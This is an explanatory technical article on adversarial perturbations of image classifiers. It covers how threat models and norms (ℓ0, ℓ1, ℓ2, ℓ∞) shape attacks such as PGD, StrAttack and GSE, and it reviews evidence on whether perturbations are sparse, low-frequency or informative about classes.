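# Adversarial perturbations under different threat models: noise, meaningful change and what they show about classifiers

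## What is a threat model, and what would make a perturbation meaningful?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen from a set of allowed changes to make a classifier err. That set is the threat model. It is usually defined by a distance measure and a budget, and the attacker may submit any input whose distance from the original is within the budget. Nearly all the research concerns images. Under some threat models the perturbation resembles television static, while under others it shifts the edge of an object or turns one thing into another. Researchers disagree about whether such changes mean anything, partly because they use "meaningful" for several properties.

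### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function from images to labels. Each image is represented as a list of numbers between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness), with one number per pixel in greyscale and three in colour. CIFAR-10, a dataset used for many of the results in this field, contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as frog and truck, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score.

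Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the classifier does badly. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 90%, and 4.6 if it is 1%. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the image. Each entry of this input gradient corresponds to one coordinate of the image and gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that coordinate increased slightly and the others stayed the same.

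Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported adversarial perturbations for deep networks. For every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that caused an error. Their comparison with random noise on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, shows that adversarial changes act differently from noise, whatever they look like. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet a classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

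A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple reason. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of *n* pixels and an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the attacker shifts the score most by changing every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average absolute value of the weights, so for a fixed ε the shift grows with the number of pixels. Random noise of the same size changes the score little because its contributions mostly cancel.

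### The attack as a search

Write *S(x)* for the set of images that the threat model allows in place of *x*, and *L* for the loss. An untargeted attack, which only needs some error, looks for the allowed image with the highest loss on the true label *y*:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(x', y)$$

A targeted attack needs one particular wrong label *t*, so it looks for the allowed image with the *lowest* loss on *t*.

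Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the outcome (the classifier must output *t*) and minimised the length of the change. Their version measures how far each image is from the nearest error, while the fixed-set version tests whether an error exists within a given budget. If the attacks worked perfectly, both versions would identify the same images as vulnerable, but they might not produce the same image. A smallest-change attack stops as soon as the label flips, whereas an attack that maximises loss will generally use the rest of its budget to push the image deeper into the wrong class, so its perturbation may show more of that class.

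Security researchers often use the term "threat model" to cover more than *S(x)*, the set of allowed changes. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) also specifies the attacker's goal and knowledge. In its white-box setting, the attacker knows the architecture, weights, gradients and defence, but cannot touch the training data. The set of allowed changes matters most for how a perturbation looks.

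A threat model limits how much an attacker can change an image, and this limit is supposed to keep the true label fixed. Without it, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) states the usual assumption that a change people cannot perceive leaves the content of the image as it was. But most threat models measure the distance between images as lists of numbers rather than how different they look to people. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that the ball of images within a given distance of the original is not a complete theory of perceptual similarity.

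### Four ways to measure size

The usual distances are the ℓp norms of the perturbation δ, the list of differences between the new image and the original. The ℓ0 norm counts the coordinates that changed (strictly, it is not a norm, since doubling δ leaves the count unchanged). The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change.

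One perturbation of a greyscale image changes a single pixel by 0.5, half the full range from black to white. Another changes 100 pixels by 0.05 each.

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changed by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 pixels changed by 0.05 each | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The two perturbations have the same Euclidean length, since √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5. The spread-out change is ten times smaller than the single speck in ℓ∞, but ten times larger in ℓ1 and a hundred times larger in ℓ0. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a common choice for CIFAR-10, could use either. An attacker with an ℓ0 budget of 10 pixels, one of the budgets in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), could use only the speck. The most common budget, ℓ∞ at 8/255 (about 0.03), rules out both, but it lets the attacker change every pixel in the image by a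 little less than the spread-out perturbation changes each of its 100. Distances other than norms are also possible. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) measures a perturbation by how much pixel intensity it moves and how far.

### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can search *S(x)* exhaustively, so attackers climb. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name goes uphill on the loss. In the ℓ∞ form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each round computes

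$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_{S(x)}\left( x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign} \, \nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y) \right)$$

The attack starts at the original image or at a random point in the allowed set. It computes the input gradient and moves every coordinate by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss. If this takes the image outside the allowed set, a projection returns it to the nearest allowed point. The attack then repeats these steps with a new gradient.

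Under an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel to within the budget of its original value. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.40, the budget is 0.03 and the step is 0.01. Three steps upward take it to 0.43. A fourth would take it to 0.44, so the projection returns it to 0.43, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. Other distances need a different step and projection, but Wong and colleagues use the same loop for any allowed set that one can project onto.

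When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But the perturbations pointed in almost unrelated directions, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. PGD therefore returns one of a great many perturbations that would have raised the loss about as much, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting the details of any single one.

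### Training against attacks, and measuring the result

Adversarial training puts this loop inside the training of the classifier. For each training image, PGD first finds a perturbed version with high loss under the current weights. The training step then changes the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed version. As the weights change, so do the perturbations. Mądry and colleagues write the whole procedure as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

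$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L_\theta(x', y) \right]$$

where θ stands for the weights and the expectation is an average over the data. The threat model thus enters twice, first as a limit on the attacker and then as part of what the classifier learns. A classifier that has seen only ordinary data is a standard classifier; one that somebody trained or built to resist a stated threat model is a robust classifier.

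Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under the strongest available attack. The usual attack is AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as an ensemble of two PGD variants, Fast Adaptive Boundary and Square Attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results for 186 robust classifiers. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 gets 93.6% of ordinary images right and 75.28% under attack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against the strongest attacks they tried. The best standard classifier gets 99.5% of ordinary images right, so robust classifiers are still less accurate on ordinary images.

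Robust accuracy measured by attacks can only overestimate robustness, because an attack can miss an error that exists. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no allowed change alters the label. One way to get such a proof is to build the network so that its output changes only slowly as the input changes. Take a classifier that decides between two classes by the sign of a single score, and suppose the score cannot change by more than *K* times the Euclidean length of the perturbation. If the score is 0.6 and *K* is 1, no perturbation shorter than 0.6 can flip the sign. This guarantee covers both perturbations in the table above, whatever they look like.

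*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this approach to certify that 55.8% of CIFAR-10 test images are classified correctly under any perturbation within an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, or about 0.42. The 20 robust classifiers in Bunzel's ℓ2 collection average 76% at the slightly larger budget of 0.5, but that figure was measured with attacks and isn't proven. Because the classifiers differ, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from conservative certificates and how much from errors the attacks missed. Another method, randomised smoothing, averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

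### Four things "meaningful" can mean

Neither robust accuracy nor a certificate depends on what the perturbation looks like. Researchers describe its appearance with words such as "semantic", "interpretable" and "meaningful", which cover at least four properties, each with its own test.

(a) People recognise something in the perturbation itself. The test is to show them the difference between the original and perturbed images, usually with the contrast turned up, and ask what it depicts.

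(b) Adding the perturbation changes what people see in the image. To test this, people look at the perturbed image. If they now see a 7 where there was a 3, it is doubtful that the attack succeeded, because a classifier that answers "7" has arguably made no mistake, though its answer is still an error under the formulas above.

(c) Someone can describe the perturbation as a change in a nameable attribute, such as a bluer sky or a rougher surface.

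(d) The perturbation contains patterns that predict the label on new data. This can be checked without human inspection by training a new classifier on perturbed images, labelled with the attacker's targets, and testing it on unaltered images.

These are easy to confuse. *AEGIS* (2026), on detecting attacks on vision sensors, describes ordinary perturbations as leaving the "human-perceived semantics" of the image alone, which is a claim about (b). It then calls attacks "semantic" if they alter texture, material or context, which is (c). Repainting a car meets (c), even though people still see a car.

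The other tests can also give different results for the same perturbation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used perturbations that pass (d) but fail (b). They trained a classifier on images whose labels looked clearly wrong to people and matched only the perturbations. The classifier reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where guessing gives 10%.

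A perturbation can fail (a) even when its origin is known. Goodfellow and colleagues studied a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, for which the most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation is given exactly by the signs of the classifier's weights. This perturbation raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, but a person looking at it would not readily connect it with 3s or 7s.

By contrast, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, averaged perturbations from 270 networks and showed people the result on its own, with the contrast adjusted. Choosing from twenty classes, participants picked the original image's class 80.7% of the time. This clearly satisfies (a) but leaves (b) open, because participants were not looking at perturbed photographs and the class they identified was not the wrong one the classifier had switched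 to.

Some perturbations seem to fail (d) too. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, distinguish attacks that exploit predictive patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one trained network and mostly do not fool other networks of the same design. They expect the two to lie on a spectrum, so a perturbation may be partly one and partly the other.

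## How does the choice of norm shape the perturbation?

PGD increases the loss in small steps, and over a small enough step the loss is almost linear. The gradient and the norm together explain most of why some perturbations cover the whole image while others change only a few pixels.

### One step on a straight slope

Let *g* be the input gradient. A small perturbation δ raises the loss by about ⟨*g*, δ⟩, the sum of each coordinate's gradient times its change. For a single step the attacker therefore solves

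$$\max_{\delta} \; \langle g, \delta \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Each change should have the same sign as its gradient. What remains is how to divide the budget among the coordinates. For *p* strictly between 1 and infinity, the best division satisfies

$$|g_i| = \lambda \, p \, |\delta_i|^{p-1}$$

with the same constant λ for every coordinate. The left side is the gain from enlarging the change at coordinate *i* slightly, and the right side is what the enlargement costs in budget. If the two differed somewhere, the attacker could do better by shifting budget from one coordinate to another. Solving for δ gives

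$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g_i) \, \frac{|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}}{\left( \sum_j |g_j|^{p/(p-1)} \right)^{1/p}}$$

The denominator only scales the perturbation to fit the budget. The shape comes from the numerator, where the size of each change is proportional to |*g*ᵢ| raised to the power 1/(*p* − 1). Take an image with three coordinates, a gradient of (4, 2, 1) and a budget of 1:

| Norm | Ratio of the changes | Perturbation | Rise in the loss |
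|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 : 1 : 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 7 |
| ℓ2 | 4 : 2 : 1 | (0.87, 0.44, 0.22) | 4.58 |
| ℓ1.5 | 16 : 4 : 1 | (0.92, 0.23, 0.06) | 4.18 |
| ℓ1 | 1 : 0 : 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 4 |

The last column does not rank the norms, because a budget of 1 allows much more change in ℓ∞ than in ℓ1.

Under ℓ∞, the case Goodfellow and colleagues worked out, the attacker changes every coordinate by the full ε. Under ℓ1, a unit of change uses the same amount of the perturbation budget at any coordinate, however much that coordinate has already changed. The attacker therefore puts the whole budget into the coordinate with the steepest gradient, or splits it freely among coordinates that tie. For any *p* between 1 and ∞, the first small change to a coordinate uses almost none of the budget, and further changes of the same size use more. The attacker then changes every coordinate with a nonzero gradient,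 and changes the steeper ones more.

On a real image, the ℓ∞ step keeps only the signs of the gradient, so a patch of blank sky changes as much as an animal's eye, even though the sky hardly affects the score. Neighbouring signs often differ, which makes the perturbation look like static across the whole image. The ℓ2 step is the gradient rescaled, so the perturbation is strong where the classifier is sensitive and faint elsewhere. The ℓ1 step gives isolated dots, which are often coloured because changing only the red value of a pixel makes a red or cyan speck.

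In real images, pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much each coordinate can change. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) gives the solution with this limit included. Each coordinate follows the power law until it reaches its limit, and the unused budget goes to the others. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 4 on a CIFAR-10 image must therefore change at least four coordinates to use it all. The gradient also shifts after every step, so the steepest coordinate may change, and actual ℓ1 perturbations have dozens of dots or more.

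### Between ℓ1 and ℓ2

Researchers mostly choose among ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ by convention. Duhme and colleagues tested values of *p* from 1 to 2, in steps of 0.05, against nine networks (five convolutional, four transformers) on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, flower photographs and German traffic signs. The power law predicts that a coordinate with twice the gradient of its neighbour gets twice the change at *p* = 2, four times at 1.5, about ten times at 1.3 and 1,024 times at 1.1.

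Equal budgets in different norms do not make equally strong attacks. To match attacks by strength, Duhme and colleagues chose the budget for each network, dataset and *p* that cut accuracy to one third of its normal value.

They measured sparsity with the Gini index and the Hoyer measure. Economists use the Gini index to measure wealth inequality, and here it measures how unequal the sizes of the changes are. The Hoyer measure compares the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the perturbation and runs from 0, when all changes are the same size, to 1, when only one coordinate changes. The four perturbations in the table above have Hoyer scores of 0, 0.28, 0.63 and 1. Both measures treat a tiny change as nearly no change, whereas ℓ0 counts all nonzero changes equally.

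They used three smoothness measures of their own. Two smooth the perturbation increasingly strongly, one with a Gaussian blur and the other by removing high frequencies, and record how much it changes. The third predicts each pixel from the values and slopes of its neighbours and records the error. As defined, none corrects for the overall size of the perturbation, so a low smoothness score may partly reflect a large perturbation.

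Smoothness rose with *p* and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity fell steeply between 1.4 and 1.8, as the power law predicts, but it was not highest at *p* = 1. Both sparsity measures had a peak near 1.3, which was their maximum against adversarially trained networks. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change of algorithm, since they used one attack at *p* = 1 and another, which is undefined there, from 1.01 upward. For most networks, the ℓ1 attack changed more pixels than the other attack did at 1.01. But the change of algorithm comes between 1 and 1.01, so it can't by itself explain why sparsity was higher at 1.3 than at 1.1. The limited pixel range may be part of the reason. If a network resists sparse attacks, the attacker needs a large ℓ1 budget to reach the target accuracy. The most effective pixels then reach the limits of their range, and the rest of the budget has to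 be spread over other pixels. This fits their finding that attacks with *p* near 1 had to change a large fraction of the pixels against adversarially trained networks.

Duhme and colleagues scaled all five measures to run from 0 to 1 and chose the *p* that made the lowest of the five as high as possible. The best *p* was about 1.3 for convolutional networks and mostly 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers, which varied more. For one transformer, it rose from 1.3 to 1.7 after adversarial training. They recommend 1.3 to 1.5 overall, a range that includes the ℓ1.5 norm others had already chosen by eye for images meant to explain a classifier's decision. The recommendation depends on this way of weighting sparsity and smoothness, and no human viewers judged the images.

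### Do ℓ1 attacks need their dots?

If the loss is approximated as linear, an ℓ1 attacker raises it most by putting the whole budget on the coordinate with the steepest gradient, so the perturbation looks like isolated dots. How much smaller the increase would be if the attacker spread the change depends on how quickly the gradient falls off from the steepest coordinate to the next. Suppose the budget is 1 and no coordinate may take more than half of it. With a gradient of (4, 2, 1), the best step is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the loss rises by 3 instead of 4. With a gradient of (4, 3.9, 3.8), the same limit reduces the gain by only about 1%. An image has thousands of coordinates, and many of them may have gradients nearly as steep as the steepest.

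In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) measured this loss. They kept the ℓ1 budget fixed (4 on CIFAR images and 20 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) and capped the change to any single coordinate. They tightened the cap in stages from 1, which is no restriction, to 2/255. They tested three existing ℓ1 attacks on six standard classifiers and, for each of the 18 combinations, looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success.

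The selection rule required each cap to preserve at least 95% of the attack's success, and in all 18 settings a cap of 32/255 or tighter was enough. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change to any coordinate fell by a median of 80%. Because the rule guaranteed at least 95%, the tightness of the caps is more informative than the 97% figure. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, one attack kept 95% of its success with no coordinate changing by more than 4/255, half the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10.

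The capped attacks might have used less of their ℓ1 budget, so Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on the same images with exactly the ℓ1 amount that the capped attack had used. They measured effective support, the squared ℓ1 norm divided by the squared ℓ2 norm, which equals *n* when *n* coordinates change by the same amount. On ResNet-50, the cap raised the median effective support from 215 to 1,770 coordinates and lowered the median largest change from 0.457 to 0.016. The two attacks made about the same total change but distributed it very differently, and both fooled the classifier on nearly all of these images.

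Making a concentrated perturbation and trimming its dots afterwards works much less well than searching under the cap from the start. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, one attack succeeded 47% of the time when its finished perturbation was trimmed and 92% when it searched under the cap. Another attack, which looks for the smallest successful change and so has no margin to lose, succeeded 4% of the time with trimming and 92% without it. The dots are therefore necessary to the perturbation that contains them, but an attack can succeed without them. If deleting a dot makes the classifier recover, that shows only that this perturbation depended on that pixel, not that the classifier does.

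These percentages compare attacks with a limited number of steps, and the uncapped attacks sometimes succeeded less often than they could have. Against a transformer on ImageNet, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the cap evidently helped the search. On CIFAR-10, one of the attacks kept about 96% of its success whether it had one restart or five.

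Adversarially trained classifiers gave mixed results. One trained against ℓ1 attacks still allowed a cap of 32/255. For a transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks, one of the two attacks tested lost more than 5% of its success under every cap, but the other lost nothing at a cap of 4/255 on the ImageNet version of the same transformer. ℓ∞ training may make a classifier robust to small changes everywhere, leaving the ℓ1 attacker only large changes in a few places. At best, this explains only the first attack's result. When Duhme and colleagues trained their networks against ℓp attacks with *p* between 1 and 2, the perturbations became *less* sparse. The norm used in training may affect the perturbation's shape as much as the norm used in the attack.

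### Few pixels, or a few patches

An attacker who wants to change as few pixels as possible can penalise the ℓ0 norm directly. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, minimise

$$f(x + \delta, t) + \lambda \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.05$$

where *f* is the loss on the target label *t* and λ sets the price of each changed coordinate. The "homotopy" consists of starting with a price so high that nothing changes and then lowering it little by little, so that a few more coordinates enter at each stage. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, they needed to change an average of 387 of an image's 268,203 coordinates, or 0.14%.

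Scattered single pixels are hard to interpret, and several groups have tried to get coherent regions instead. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, introduced the idea with an attack called StrAttack. They slide a square window across the image to divide the perturbation into groups of neighbouring pixels, and add to the attacker's objective the penalty

$$\sum_{G} \|\delta_G\|_2$$

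where δ_G is the part of the perturbation inside group *G*. Suppose the attacker changes four coordinates by 0.1 each. If all four are in one group, the penalty is √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. If each is in a separate group, it is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The penalty acts like ℓ1 between groups and like ℓ2 within them, so most patches stay untouched while the changes inside an active patch are graded.

On ImageNet, StrAttack changed about 52,000 coordinates per image on average, while a standard attack that minimises ℓ2 length changed about 263,000. StrAttack's perturbations were longer (1.06 against 0.68 in ℓ2), and their largest change was two and a half times as big. When Xu and colleagues deleted the smallest changes from the ℓ2 attack's perturbations until they were as sparse as StrAttack's, only 6.7% of the resulting images still fooled the network.

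Later methods replace the penalty with something closer to a count. Zhu and colleagues have a grouped version that charges a fixed price for every group containing any change at all. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use a smooth approximation to this count in their attack, ATOS:

$$\sum_{G} \left( 1 - \exp\left( -\frac{\|\delta_G\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} \right) \right)$$

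When σ is small, an untouched group contributes 0 and a changed group contributes almost 1. The attack starts with a large σ, which makes the problem easier to solve, and shrinks σ in stages. Because the windows overlap, the attack is not tied to a fixed grid, and a compact blob touches fewer windows than the same number of scattered pixels would.

The attack in *GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2023) has two phases. The first selects pixels using a penalty based on the square roots of the changes, and repeatedly reduces the penalty for pixels near those already chosen. The second searches for a perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm that changes only the selected pixels. Against a standard ResNet-50, the untargeted attack changed about 1,600 pixels in 8 clusters, compared with 7,300 pixels in 15 clusters for StrAttack. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, GSE changed about 14,000 pixels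 and still failed on 1.5% of the images.

### Whether the patches explain the decision

All four groups say their perturbations help explain the classifier. Xu and colleagues show an ostrich that the network classifies as a unicycle after changes to a region matching a unicycle's frame, and a goose that it classifies as a sorrel horse after changes to the goose's head. The idea is sound, because a successful perturbation demonstrates that altering a region in a particular way changes the network's output, whereas a heat map of "important" regions is only a claim about the network.

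The further step is to say that these are the regions the classifier relies on, and the usual evidence for it is overlap with a heat map. A class activation map takes the features in a network's last convolutional layer, weights each by how much it contributes to the score of a given class, and shows where in the image the total is high. Xu and colleagues turned the map into a mask *B* with 1 in the highlighted region and 0 elsewhere, and computed

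$$\frac{\| B \circ \delta \|_2}{\| \delta \|_2}$$

where the circle means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The score is 1 if the whole perturbation lies inside the mask. Over 500 ImageNet examples it averaged 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for the ℓ2 attack. Since the score is a ratio of lengths, these averages correspond to roughly 59% and 42% of the squared perturbation. An even wash over the whole image would score 0.55 if the mask covered 30% of it, so the gap between the two attacks says more than either number alone. It is a modest gap.

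Xu and colleagues, Sadiku and colleagues and Heshmati and colleagues also compute this score with a different mask, which marks the pixels where a change would most raise the target's score and lower the original's. That mask comes from the network's own gradients, which the attacks also follow. In the three-coordinate example, with a mask on the steepest coordinate only, the score is 0.58 for the ℓ∞ step, 0.87 for ℓ2, 0.97 for ℓ1.5 and 1 for ℓ1. The gradient is the same each time, so these differences come from the choice of norm and give no new information about the classifier. Concentration isn't the only factor, since Sadiku and colleagues found that grouped attacks scored higher than two attacks that change scattered single pixels. A higher score doesn't show that the perturbation means more to a person.

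A more direct problem with the inference is that the classifier may be easiest to fool through pixels off the object, and the grouping penalty moves the attack away from them. Zhu and colleagues noticed that without grouping, the changed pixels were not always on the object, because their algorithm found pixels elsewhere that did more to fool the network. With grouping, the algorithm selects the patches with the largest combined effect, and these are usually on the object's most distinctive parts.

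The pixel counts support the same conclusion. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, grouping raised the number of changed coordinates in Zhu and colleagues' attack from about 2,700 to 7,700. In Heshmati and colleagues' untargeted attacks on a ResNet-152, it raised the number of changed pixels from 98 to 666. A grouped attack searches for the patches that, altered together, flip the decision at the lowest penalty. Finding them may well be useful, but it is not the same as finding the pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive. In GSE, the method itself partly produces the clusters, since choosing one pixel lowers the penalty for changing its neighbours.

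Other choices also affect where the changes land. Duhme and colleagues saw that their ℓ1 attack put its changes on the main object more than the other attack did at *p* just above 1, although the two norms are almost identical. This difference largely disappeared after adversarial training. Heshmati and colleagues found that against a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square tiles before processing it, even their ungrouped perturbations followed the tiles. They conclude that perturbations against standard networks lie only partly on the object and reflect how the network processes the image, not anything meaningful to the human eye. (They do offer their perturbations against *robust* networks as explanations.)

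The activation map is also an imperfect measure. For a ResNet-50 with the usual input size, it has only 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, so a patch can overlap the highlighted region without touching the detail the network used. The map and the perturbation are also both computed from the same network's response to the same image, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent observations would be. In five of six images from Zhu and colleagues, the grouped changes covered the labelled object. The exception was a photograph of a killer whale and its trainer. They suggest that the network had learned to associate trainers with killer whales, and they take the activation map as confirmation. This explanation is plausible, but covering the trainer, or testing whales without trainers, would be a better check.

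### Fine grain or broad shading

Spatial frequency is another way to describe a perturbation's shape. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the image, such as a slow shift from light to dark, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next, as in static. Any image is a sum of such patterns, and the discrete cosine transform calculates the amount of each.

The norm has some influence on the perturbation's frequency content. Suppose the gradient along a row of six pixels is (3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3), a smooth slope. The ℓ2 step keeps the slope, while the ℓ∞ step takes the signs, giving (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1), which has a sharp edge in the middle and therefore contains high frequencies. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) points out that taking signs moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies. The ℓ1 step produces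 a single dot, which is spread across the whole range of frequencies.

The dataset seems to matter more than the norm. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) gave early evidence that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. Every attack it tested changed mostly the middle and high frequencies, but it used only 200 images, all from CIFAR-10. Maiya and colleagues compared datasets and found that the high-frequency pattern held for standard classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 but not for those trained on ImageNet or Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), where the perturbations were concentrated in the low and middle frequencies. When they restricted the attack to one frequency at a time, high frequencies did the most damage to standard CIFAR-10 classifiers, and low frequencies did the most to adversarially trained ones. On the two larger datasets, adversarial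 training improved robustness across the spectrum without reversing the pattern. The difference between datasets also appeared with ℓ2 attacks, so the sign step in ℓ∞ attacks cannot be its cause.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests why. Maiya and colleagues trained classifiers on images after removing 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the range. Accuracy on normal images fell by about 2% for CIFAR-10, 10% for Tiny ImageNet and 35% for ImageNet. ImageNet classifiers apparently depend much more on broad structure than CIFAR-10 classifiers, which can manage with fine detail, and the attacks change the features that each classifier uses.

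The datasets differ in many ways besides frequency, so the clearest evidence comes from changing only the frequencies of one dataset. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) did this by "flipping" CIFAR-10, which swapped the information carried by low and high frequencies. During adversarial training on the flipped images, the ℓ2 perturbations were concentrated in the high frequencies, with almost nothing in the low ones, the reverse of what happened on the original images. The experiment covered only one network design and one norm, but because the design and the attack were the same for both versions of the dataset, the reversal is hard to explain unless the data determine much of the perturbations' frequency content.

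Image size does not account for the difference. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) separated perturbations against standard classifiers into low- and high-frequency parts and found that each part caused errors on its own. The high-frequency part did more harm on CIFAR-10 and the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100, although both datasets consist of 32-by-32-pixel photographs and differ mainly in their classes.

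*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) found evidence against dependence on the dataset. With four networks and two attacks, the perturbations appeared mainly in the upper part of the low-frequency range on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet alike. This paper and Maiya and colleagues may disagree because they measured different things. The 2024 paper compared the original and perturbed images band by band, so its result depends on how much of the original image is in each band as well as on the perturbation. Maiya and colleagues measured which frequencies affect the classifier. A perturbation can be large relative to the image in one band but affect the classifier mostly through another.

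If perturbations were always fine-grained, defences could remove them by blurring an image or compressing it as a JPEG before classification. Maiya and colleagues note that such defences had some early success, mostly in tests on CIFAR-10, but that their effectiveness on larger datasets is doubtful. They also report that on those datasets, low-frequency perturbations can be imperceptible to people.

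## Does a perturbation that looks like noise carry information about the classes?

The norm and the dataset largely determine where a perturbation changes an image and how fine-grained the changes are, but not whether the changes are related to the classes. A perturbation that looks like static could be meaningless, or it could consist of thousands of patterns too faint for a person to see, each slightly correlated with the label, which a classifier can add up. Most of the evidence comes from training new classifiers on perturbed images.

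### Many weak clues

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built the faint patterns into a toy problem. Each input has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and *d* + 1 features. The first feature equals *y* 95% of the time and −*y* otherwise. Each of the other *d* features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean η*y* and variance 1. If η = 3/√*d* and *d* = 10,000, the mean is 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and a guess based on just one of these *d* features is right only 51% of the time.

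The average of all the weak features predicts the label much better. Averaging leaves the mean at η*y* but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√*d*, so the mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero for any *d*. The sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features rather than the one that is right 95% of the time.

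An attacker can defeat it by shifting every weak feature by 2η against the label, which turns each mean from η*y* into −η*y*. The average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The size of this shift depends on the norm:

| Weak features | Mean of each | Accuracy of the average | Shift in ℓ∞ | Shift in ℓ2 | Shift in ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 99.9% | 0.6 | 6 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.06 | 6 | 600 |

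As the number of features grows, the attack becomes cheaper in ℓ∞, costs the same in ℓ2 and becomes more expensive in ℓ1. (Inputs also get longer, so an ℓ2 shift of 6 falls from more than half the typical length of an input to about 6% of it.)

Whether a pattern is robust therefore depends on the norm. With 10,000 weak features and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, the attacker can reverse the sign of their average but can move the first feature only from 1 to 0.94. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, the attacker can flip the first feature from 1 to −1. Spreading the same budget over the weak features lowers each mean only from 0.03 to 0.01, so their average still gives the right label 84% of the time.

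The toy problem also shows how an informative perturbation can look random. In an image, some pixels might be slightly brighter for one class and others slightly darker, with no visible pattern. The ℓ∞ perturbation would then be a mix of +0.06 and −0.06 entries that looks like static, although every entry moves the image towards the other class.

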